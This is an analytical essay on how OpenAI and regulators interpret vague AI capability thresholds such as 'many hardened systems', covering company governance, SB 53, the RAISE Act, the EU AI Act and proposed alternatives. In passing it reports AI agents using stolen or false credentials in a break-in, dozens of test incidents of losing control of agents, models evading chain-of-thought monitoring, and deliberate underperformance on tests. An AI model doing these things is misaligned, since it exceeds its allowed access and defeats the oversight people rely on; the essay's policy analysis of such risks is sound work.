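Microsoft and OpenAI never published a clearer definition of AGI. They first made it harder for OpenAI to interpret the definition by itself, then replaced much of the definition with dates and a cap. Microsoft had the bargaining power to insist on such changes, but the public has no such power when a developer interprets its own safety framework.

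Dates are also a poor substitute for a capability threshold. They worked for payments because the companies mainly needed to know when the payments would end. A developer could promise to have stronger safeguards by a certain date, but a dangerous model might arrive sooner.

An expert panel is easier to adapt, but it would have to review models without waiting for the developer to declare that they had crossed the threshold. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025 would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from the declaration, so Microsoft mainly needed protection against a premature one. With a capability threshold, the developer usually gains by finding that a model has *not* crossed it. A panel that waited for a declaration would never see the models that the developer had wrongly judged to be below the threshold.

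## Who interprets AI thresholds now?

OpenAI's managers decide what the words in its capability thresholds cover. Outsiders can test a model or criticize a finding, and some governments can now penalize a developer that violates its own safety framework.

### How OpenAI reaches a finding

After reviewing a model's test results, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. The group sends its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and which remaining risks to accept. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

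The framework's appendix on decision-making limits the Safety Advisory Group's independence. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, and may reappoint members after their one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, so that the group can't "filibuster" urgent decisions. But this means that an executive who expects an unwelcome reading of "hardened" doesn't have to wait for it.

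The framework doesn't make clear who has final authority over a classification. One section has the committee determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, while the appendix gives leadership "all final decisions". Suppose the committee finds a model Critical, but the chief executive thinks that two exploits aren't "many". On one reading, the chief executive must accept the classification and can decide only how to respond. On the other, the chief executive can also reject the classification, and with it the duty to halt development.

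When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the committee makes the final decision. The framework has no such rule for unclear words in a threshold.

OpenAI's findings don't always fit the three options either. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level" of cyber capability. OpenAI could therefore apply its strictest security to work on Astra without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

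OpenAI promises to document the committee's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. The public gets the reasoning behind a release, though OpenAI may redact parts of it. OpenAI may therefore have an internal record of how the committee interpreted "many". Later committees could treat that record as a precedent, but outsiders couldn't check whether they had followed it.

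The people who interpret the framework can also rewrite it, since changes go through the same committee and executives. This could make their interpretations more honest, because they can replace a bad threshold openly instead of stretching its words. But they can also remove a word that has become inconvenient. Axios reported that OpenAI was already planning a rewrite two weeks before it classified Astra.

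### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The committee depends on the staff who choose and run the tests. On 17 August, Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reportedly divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams.

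OpenAI denied this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different subjects, so the dispute is mainly about whether those people still form a team.

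Dividing the work by subject could affect how OpenAI reads its thresholds. The phrase "without human intervention" appears in the Critical thresholds for both biology and cybersecurity. One leader might decide that the phrase allows staff to reload a laboratory machine, while another decides that it rules out even a second prompt, and someone above them would have to notice the inconsistency. But specialists are also more likely to know what a technical word means in their own field. There is no public evidence that the change affected the finding on Astra.

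### What happens when a rival releases a dangerous model?

OpenAI's clause on rival releases lets it lower its safeguard requirements if a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. The overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

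Suppose a rival releases a model that can find zero-days, with no safeguards against criminal use. If OpenAI's model refuses similar requests, criminals can use the rival's model instead, while defenders who prefer OpenAI's lose a useful tool. OpenAI's safeguards then hinder defenders as much as before but prevent less harm.

To use this clause, OpenAI has to apply its vague thresholds to another company's model, which it may not be able to test with the safeguards off. It also has an incentive to read "hardened" strictly for its own model, to avoid duties, and leniently for a rival's, to make it easier to find that the rival has reached the same level. OpenAI could show good faith by publishing one reading and using it for both models.

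The requirement to stay "more protective" than the rival is a weak limit, because even a modest safeguard is more protective than none. If several developers had the same clause, each could set its safeguards just above those of the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk is a stronger limit, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

A rival's release can also influence OpenAI less visibly. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a rival's model affected this judgment. Neither provision changes a model's classification, so if Astra is Critical, it remains Critical whatever other companies release.

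### Anthropic's procedure

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model needed stronger safeguards. Before they decided, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities and sought comments from experts inside and outside the company.

Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company. The Trust could object to a doubtful interpretation and might eventually change the board, but it couldn't veto a classification. As at OpenAI, the people who interpreted the threshold worked for the developer.

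### Can outside evaluators decide?

Outside evaluators supply evidence to OpenAI but can't classify its models. They include companies such as Irregular and government bodies such as Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing of a model's capabilities if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testing is "available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for opinions, which it considers along with other evidence.

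OpenAI's finding on Astra shows that an evaluator's conclusion does little to bind the company. Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI still classified the model as Critical. AISI supported the finding three months later. If AISI had found that Astra fell well short of the threshold, OpenAI could still have kept the rating.

Evaluators still have some influence over what the words mean. When AISI built a network with strong security controls, it had to decide what a well-defended company looks like, and others can now compare later models on the same network. An evaluator that is free to publish can also embarrass a developer whose rating doesn't match the results. That pressure works only if the developer gives the evaluator enough access, and it may come after the model is released.

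### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. As enacted, it requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. They must describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

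SB 53 also prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether the developer has complied with its framework. The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

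The good-faith exception protects statements but not conduct. Suppose a court had rejected OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI had told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance", and the exception might have protected that statement if OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed it. But the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so OpenAI could still have faced a penalty for lacking the safeguards.

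To prove under SB 53 that a developer broke its framework, the attorney general has to show that the framework required something the developer didn't do. If a threshold referred to exploits against ten systems on a published list, a state judge could compare it with the test results. If it refers to "many hardened" systems, the judge has to decide what "many" and "hardened" mean before making that comparison.

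A developer might try to keep the court from reaching that question. OpenAI bases its classifications on "holistic judgment", so it could argue that it complied as long as its committee considered the evidence and reached a judgment, even a poor one. The state could reply that a threshold would then require only that the committee meet. OpenAI's argument protects the developer's discretion, but it makes the duty to comply almost worthless where the wording is vague.

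The attorney general also needs to know what happened inside the company. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general, among others. An employee who had seen the committee's reasoning would know much more about a doubtful interpretation of a threshold than someone who had only the system card.

Some breaches are easier to prove. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. The parties might disagree about whether part of a system card counts as such an assessment, but a judge can at least look for the document.

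### Which promises are legally binding?

OpenAI now has two frameworks. The Frontier Governance Framework, announced on 28 May 2026, is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and also serves as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU's Code of Practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the "foundation" of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires.

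| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Highest cybersecurity level | Critical | Tier 3, with nearly the same wording |
| Response at that level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't release the model unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
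| Use inside OpenAI | Covers agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight |

The promise to halt development is only in the Preparedness Framework. In the newer, official framework, OpenAI says it may continue developing a model if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Someone who thinks OpenAI broke its promise by training Astra in August would therefore have no commitment to halt to enforce under the official framework. The safeguards against misalignment at the center of the February dispute also appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

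The attorney general might still be able to rely on the older document, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the newer one refers readers to the older one's appendix on decision-making. A lawyer could argue that this makes at least part of the Preparedness Framework binding. The attorney general could also try to use the ban on misleading statements, which covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. A promise to halt could be misleading if OpenAI never intended to keep it.

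The documents define severe harm differently, which could also give the same threshold two meanings. If "many" means enough systems to make a severe harm possible, fewer systems should count as "many" under a framework concerned with 50 deaths than under one concerned with thousands. A model could then reach Tier 3 without being Critical, even though OpenAI used almost identical words for both levels.

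OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate. If breaking any voluntary promise carried a legal penalty, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to make fewer promises. The separation lets OpenAI set itself a higher standard than the law does, but it also gives outsiders less power to enforce that standard.

### Does the law reward vague wording?

A developer that must follow its own framework has a reason to write one that is hard to break. The state can more easily disprove a claim of compliance if the framework promises a halt after ten successful exploits than if it promises "appropriate" measures after "many" exploits. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

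Vague wording is also a risk for developers, who can't be sure how a judge will read it. A precise promise lets them prove that they complied.

The penalties are probably too small to influence drafting much. For the smallest companies that the main duties cover, with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue. Delaying an important model could cost far more. Bad publicity may be a stronger reason to avoid a provable breach, but breaking a voluntary promise can also bring it.

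OpenAI's drafting gives limited support to the worry about vagueness. When the company copied its Critical cybersecurity threshold into its legal framework, it left out the most demanding consequence but did not make the threshold vaguer. A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, without changing its thresholds. SB 53 makes such changes visible by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

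OpenAI has also tried to influence who would judge its compliance. In August 2025, it urged California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). That could have left California's attorney general with little to interpret. A year later, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted a stronger version of the law it had once opposed.

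### New York and the European Union

New York nearly gave courts a standard independent of developers' own thresholds. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" is also vague, but a judge could have applied it without asking whether the developer considered its model Critical.

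Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act drops that prohibition and, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

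The EU is more demanding about how developers write thresholds. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Developers can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable for a particular risk.

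OpenAI describes its cybersecurity tiers as "measurable thresholds", although Tier 3 depends on the words "many" and "hardened". That description is fair if "measurable" means only that tests can provide evidence about a threshold, but doubtful if it means that two competent people with the same results should reach the same answer. To meet the stricter standard, OpenAI would need to publish how many systems count as "many" and which protections make a system "hardened".

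The requirement to include an unreached tier creates a more immediate problem. OpenAI's cybersecurity scale ended at Tier 3 in May, and in September the company found that Astra met the Critical threshold, which is almost identical to Tier 3. Unless OpenAI can explain why Astra is not also in Tier 3, it needs to add a Tier 4 or justify using other criteria.

These are the main enforcers and the largest fines:

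| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has the strongest powers of the three. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It doesn't have to accept the developer's classification. But it would apply the AI Act's idea of systemic risk, so it could restrict a model without deciding what OpenAI meant by "many".

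### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic damage.

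*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) summarizes the state's claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its models, that its agents used stolen or false credentials, and that it developed highly capable models without safeguards proportionate to the risk. He also alleges that the resulting danger is a public nuisance, an interference with rights the community shares.

The state's description of OpenAI's models resembles the Critical threshold. It alleges that the models can find "novel vulnerabilities" and "autonomously carry out cyberattacks", but this description doesn't include the word "hardened". The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but doesn't name the policies in that passage. If the state relies on the Preparedness Framework to prove that allegation, the court may have to interpret the framework's wording.

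The court could also find OpenAI's safeguards inadequate without deciding whether any model had reached a threshold. "In proportion to the risk" is a vague standard too, but a judge would apply it to the actual danger instead of to the label OpenAI chose. The label could still be evidence. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity before the break-in, which could help the state show that the company knew the model was dangerous.

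Using a classification this way could discourage developers from classifying models cautiously, since a High rating might later help someone sue them. But a low rating also carries legal risk, because if the model then causes an accident, the developer has to explain why it missed the danger.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). A week after filing the suit, Attorney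 General Bonta was still making the case in public (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and the allegations remained unproven.

Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to face the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. If the judge ordered specific safeguards for models with specific capabilities, OpenAI would no longer have the final say on what the words describing those capabilities meant.

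## Would numbers or better drafting settle the matter?

OpenAI could replace "many hardened systems" with "ten of the systems on this list". Two people with the same test results would then usually agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold, and a judge could check the developer's claim. Someone with a stake in the decision would have less freedom to pick a convenient meaning, but could still interpret the evidence in their own favor, as tax practitioners did when researchers gave them a numerical threshold.

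The difficulty is finding something to count that matches the danger closely enough. Accountants and lawmakers have more experience with this than AI developers do.

### The 5% rule of thumb

US companies must avoid "material" errors in their accounts. By the 1990s, some companies and auditors assumed that an error below 5% was immaterial. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, some companies were increasingly making "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings.

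The regulator's staff responded with Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, published in the Federal Register (1999). They accepted 5% as an initial step but called a percentage "only the beginning of an analysis of materiality". Under the bulletin, an error is material if a reasonable person would probably consider it important. This can include a small error, such as one that turns a loss into a profit or one that hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations.

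Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million and it earns $99 million. If managers overstate the profit by $1 million, the error is only about 1%, but it hides the shortfall from investors. Under a strict rule that ignored errors below 5%, managers could do this every year, and they would know exactly how large an overstatement the rule allowed.

A fixed number of exploits would have the same weakness. If the threshold were ten, a model with nine would not cross it, even if one of the nine worked against an operating system that most power companies use. A developer could also avoid crossing the threshold by stopping its tests after the ninth exploit.

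However, people can use judgment to excuse large errors as well as to catch small ones. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied letters between companies and the SEC. In most cases, managers had decided that an error was immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot. The managers tended to be open about this. The SEC had asked about these cases, so they don't show how managers treat errors in general. But they do suggest that a developer free to look beyond a number would sometimes explain away a high score.

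### Counting computing power

Some AI laws already set a precise numerical threshold for the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

For a typical language model, a developer can estimate the number of operations as

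C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations to train. That is just over the EU's threshold and 12% of California's.

The developer can work out this figure before training begins, whereas it can't test a model's hacking ability until the model exists. A model also can't lower the figure by deliberately underperforming.

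But the figure is a poor guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, rivaled leading models of the time on many benchmarks. It uses 37 billion parameters at once and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. As training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

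Training compute also leaves out whatever happens after training. OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra use up to 64 additional agents and work on its browser exploit for 41 hours, and none of that would count. Even the number needs some interpretation, since someone has to decide whether to include compute used for generating artificial training data or for runs the developer abandoned.

These weaknesses matter less for the laws than they would for a safety framework. Lawmakers use compute mainly to decide which developers and models have duties, and a mistake there usually means extra paperwork for a developer or less scrutiny for a model. In the EU, a developer can also argue that a model above 10²⁵ poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The SEC's staff treated 5% in much the same way.

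OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its legal framework, doesn't depend on compute thresholds. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations wouldn't help OpenAI choose between High and Critical, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra probably both exceeded it. OpenAI rated them differently because of what they could do.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a measure that is closer to capability than compute is. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

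loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were picking at random among four tokens each time.

*OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of around 0.91 and that OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. Pachocki, the chief scientist, associates the lower level with "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. He also argues that ordinary benchmarks soon stop being useful, while perplexity has stayed informative. A measure that stays informative would help OpenAI, which retired several of its own tests in 2026.

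Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. OpenAI proposed shared limits as a company in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also signed on 30 November. Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, quotes its two principles under the same title. They are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

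That criticism is too harsh for a first proposal, but OpenAI left the most important parts unspecified. "Sufficient safeguards" is at least as vague as "many hardened systems", and Abu-Fadel points out that Pachocki gave no perplexity limit, no safety milestone and no one to verify compliance. The company's later post did not fill the main gaps. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI specified neither the first cutoff nor the evidence needed to pass.

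Monitoring is also hard to measure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes experiments with two proxies for how easily people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. One is how much the model can do without writing its reasoning down, and the other is how well it can control what it writes. The researchers called both proxies imperfect. They found that lower perplexity improved reasoning that a monitor can't read, and they expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. This is a good reason to watch perplexity, since it is linked to what the first check is about, but it doesn't establish where to set the limit.

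The main objection to perplexity is that it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers teach it to solve problems and use tools. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, includes these figures for OpenAI's models:

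| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o3.

The other two drawbacks Kaplan identifies are that developers under a limit could change the loss figure by adjusting the training set-up or the test format, and that they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss with its own code, outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves.

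Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much models would still improve under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the frontier gained ten points a year, models held at one perplexity would still gain about five. Ivanov wasn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a limit on perplexity could slow progress substantially, but models would keep getting better at hacking while their perplexity stayed the same.

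Nobody knows which abilities appear at which perplexity, either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted where on OpenAI's graph each capability would fall. Even with a precise limit of 0.75, a developer couldn't say what a model at 0.76 could do to a hospital's computers.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combination would be harder to game than a single measure. But the measures will sometimes give conflicting results, and someone will then have to decide which matters most.

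### A limit on risk

Developers could also set a numerical limit on the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024), gives the example of a rule that limits how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage.

Such a rule would help define "many". Suppose it limits the increase in the annual chance of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage to one percentage point. "Many" would then mean enough systems to exceed that limit. The number would be smaller for widely used systems than for obscure ones.

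But nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably. One expert might say that Astra raises the chance by 0.2 percentage points and another might say five, and no test could show who is right. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. OpenAI has done part of this by giving figures for severe harm in its framework, but the framework doesn't state how large an increase in the probability of that harm would be too much.

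### The Critical threshold, redrafted

If capability thresholds remain, OpenAI could at least write them more precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar drafting problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, where they had to define which activities count toward a limit on the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, and that would still work if companies relabeled their activities to escape it. They accepted that the boundaries were fuzzy and preferred counting too much to counting too little.

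OpenAI could apply the same principles to the Critical condition on zero-day exploits. This is an invented redraft, and the numbers are only examples:

> A model meets this condition if it develops working zero-day exploits for at least 6 of the 20 products on a target list. Each January, security engineers from outside OpenAI choose and publish the list, which contains four browsers, four operating systems, four hospital programs, four network devices and four industrial controllers. Each product is the latest stable release on the day the test begins, with the security settings its maker recommends for businesses, and no one defends it during the test. An exploit counts as working if it lets an attacker run commands on the product and an outside tester confirms that it succeeds in at least 8 of 10 attempts on fresh copies. The model gets three runs at each product, with up to 72 hours and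 $10,000 of computing power per run, and may use any tool on a list published with the targets. A person may send only one message, a prompt that names the product and the goal, and may restart the model after an equipment failure.

The whole test would cost at most $600,000 in computing power (20 × 3 × $10,000) and could finish in three days if all the runs took place at once. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators should disclose, including the tools and resources available, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities and the checks on the results. The redraft specifies much of this before the test begins.

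It would also have changed the decision about Astra. The browser exploit took 41 hours, which is within the limit, but it wouldn't count because OpenAI's experts sent a second request. The operating-system exploit might count if the product were on the list. So OpenAI would have had at most one success from the two tests it described in detail, and would have needed to run more tests before announcing that Astra met this condition.

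The redraft can still give the wrong answer. Six of the listed products might use the same library to open compressed files. If the model finds one flaw in the library and turns it into six exploits, it meets the condition. Suppose the library's maintainers then fix the flaw before anyone else can use the model, and the model never finds another. OpenAI would have to treat the model as Critical although it was no longer dangerous. Requiring six different flaws would solve this, but then a model that used one flaw to break into all 20 products would not meet the condition.

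A dangerous model could also fail to meet the condition. The makers of the 20 listed products might use earlier AI models to find and repair flaws, because they know testers will attack those products. The new model might then break into only two of the 20 but still be able to take over the pumps at thousands of water plants, because the company that makes the pumps' controllers isn't on the list and has repaired nothing. Keeping part of the list secret until the test would reduce this problem, but outsiders would have to trust whoever chose the secret part.

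OpenAI could deal with some of these cases by using judgment only to find that a model had crossed the threshold, never to find that it hadn't. Six successes would always be enough, and fewer could be enough if other evidence showed a comparable danger. OpenAI then couldn't explain away a high score, as the managers in Acito and colleagues' study explained away large errors. But it would sometimes have to restrict a harmless model, and the decision about the water plants would still depend on what it considered "comparable".

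### Committing in advance

A developer could keep the vague words and publish its reading of them before testing a model. OpenAI could announce, for example, that "hardened" includes a browser with its default settings. This takes little effort, and it stops the developer from choosing a meaning once it knows which it prefers. The Midas Project wanted something like this in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

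Developers would have to publish their reading early. They learn a lot about a model during training, so a reading published the day before the official tests might already be self-serving. A published reading also can't cover what nobody foresaw, such as the missing protections in the copy of the browser that OpenAI's experts first gave Astra.

Setting the tests and passing scores in advance goes further. METR, then called ARC Evals, argued for much of this in 2023, when it proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Developers would state which capabilities they could handle with their current protections, how they would test for more dangerous ones and how they would respond. METR also wanted developers to avoid rushed or secretive changes to these policies.

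Fixed scores would have helped readers of Astra's system card, which doesn't give the number of successes OpenAI needed. But developers sometimes need to replace a faulty test. A reasonable compromise is to let them replace it if they run both the old and new versions on the same model and publish both results, as OpenAI did in biology. That would reveal whether the change made the result more convenient for the developer, but it wouldn't show that either test measures the danger.

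### Treating doubt as a crossing

Developers have already tried treating a model as over a threshold until they can rule that out. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex and, in part, with Astra in August 2026.

This approach puts the burden of doubt on the developer, which is sensible because the developer can pay for more tests. It works for vague words as well as missing evidence. If competent people disagree about whether five systems are "many", the developer hasn't ruled out that they are, so it must apply the safeguards even if it hasn't settled what the word means.

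"Rule out" is then the vague term. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts to break into a system. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, since a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Another 40 failures would lower that limit to about 5%, but no number of failures can lower it to zero. A developer has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. If it accepts almost none, nearly every new model will count as Critical, and people will be able to learn little from the label about which models are the most dangerous.

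The safeguards also have to start when the doubt does, and OpenAI's framework doesn't make clear whether doubt is enough to require a halt.

### Keeping a record of past readings

Developers could publish their classifications as precedents, as courts do with their decisions. An entry for Astra would state which condition the model met, how many targets OpenAI tried, and whether the second request in the browser test counted as human intervention. OpenAI would then have to follow that reading for the next model or explain why it chose a different one.

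Anthropic keeps a similar record for its safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows the goal's original wording beside its explanation of why it considered the goal complete in October. The goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but the explanation describes a comparison with bounties on the "biological weapons classifiers". The difference may be only shorthand, but readers can notice it and ask about it because both texts are on the same page.

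A record doesn't help with the first case of its kind, and a bad early reading could mislead a developer for years. OpenAI would also have to leave out details of unrepaired flaws. It could publish the number of targets and their security settings first and add the product names later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could keep one record for all its members, so that "hardened" meant the same thing at OpenAI as at Google.

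### Sending borderline cases to a panel

"Many" would be just as vague to an independent panel, but its members would have no stake in the launch. Two bills passed by California's legislature would provide some of what such a panel would need. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set requirements for AI auditors, including independence. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support for both bills, though he would prefer Congress to require such assessments nationally.

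But assessors need something to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for specifying the faster parts of its plan for a federal law, above all the one that would override state laws, far more fully than the plan's threshold definitions and the institutions that would assess models. If Congress required an independent assessment but left "hardened" undefined, the assessors would have the same problem that OpenAI has now.

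Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants the law to require testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could see a doubtful reading of a threshold while staff were still discussing it, whereas an outside panel might learn of it only from a system card. But the evaluators could only object to a classification unless they also had authority over it.

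In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes a serious case against relying on auditors at all. The paper considers a system in which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to do this convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. So the auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would end up with approval for dangerous work.

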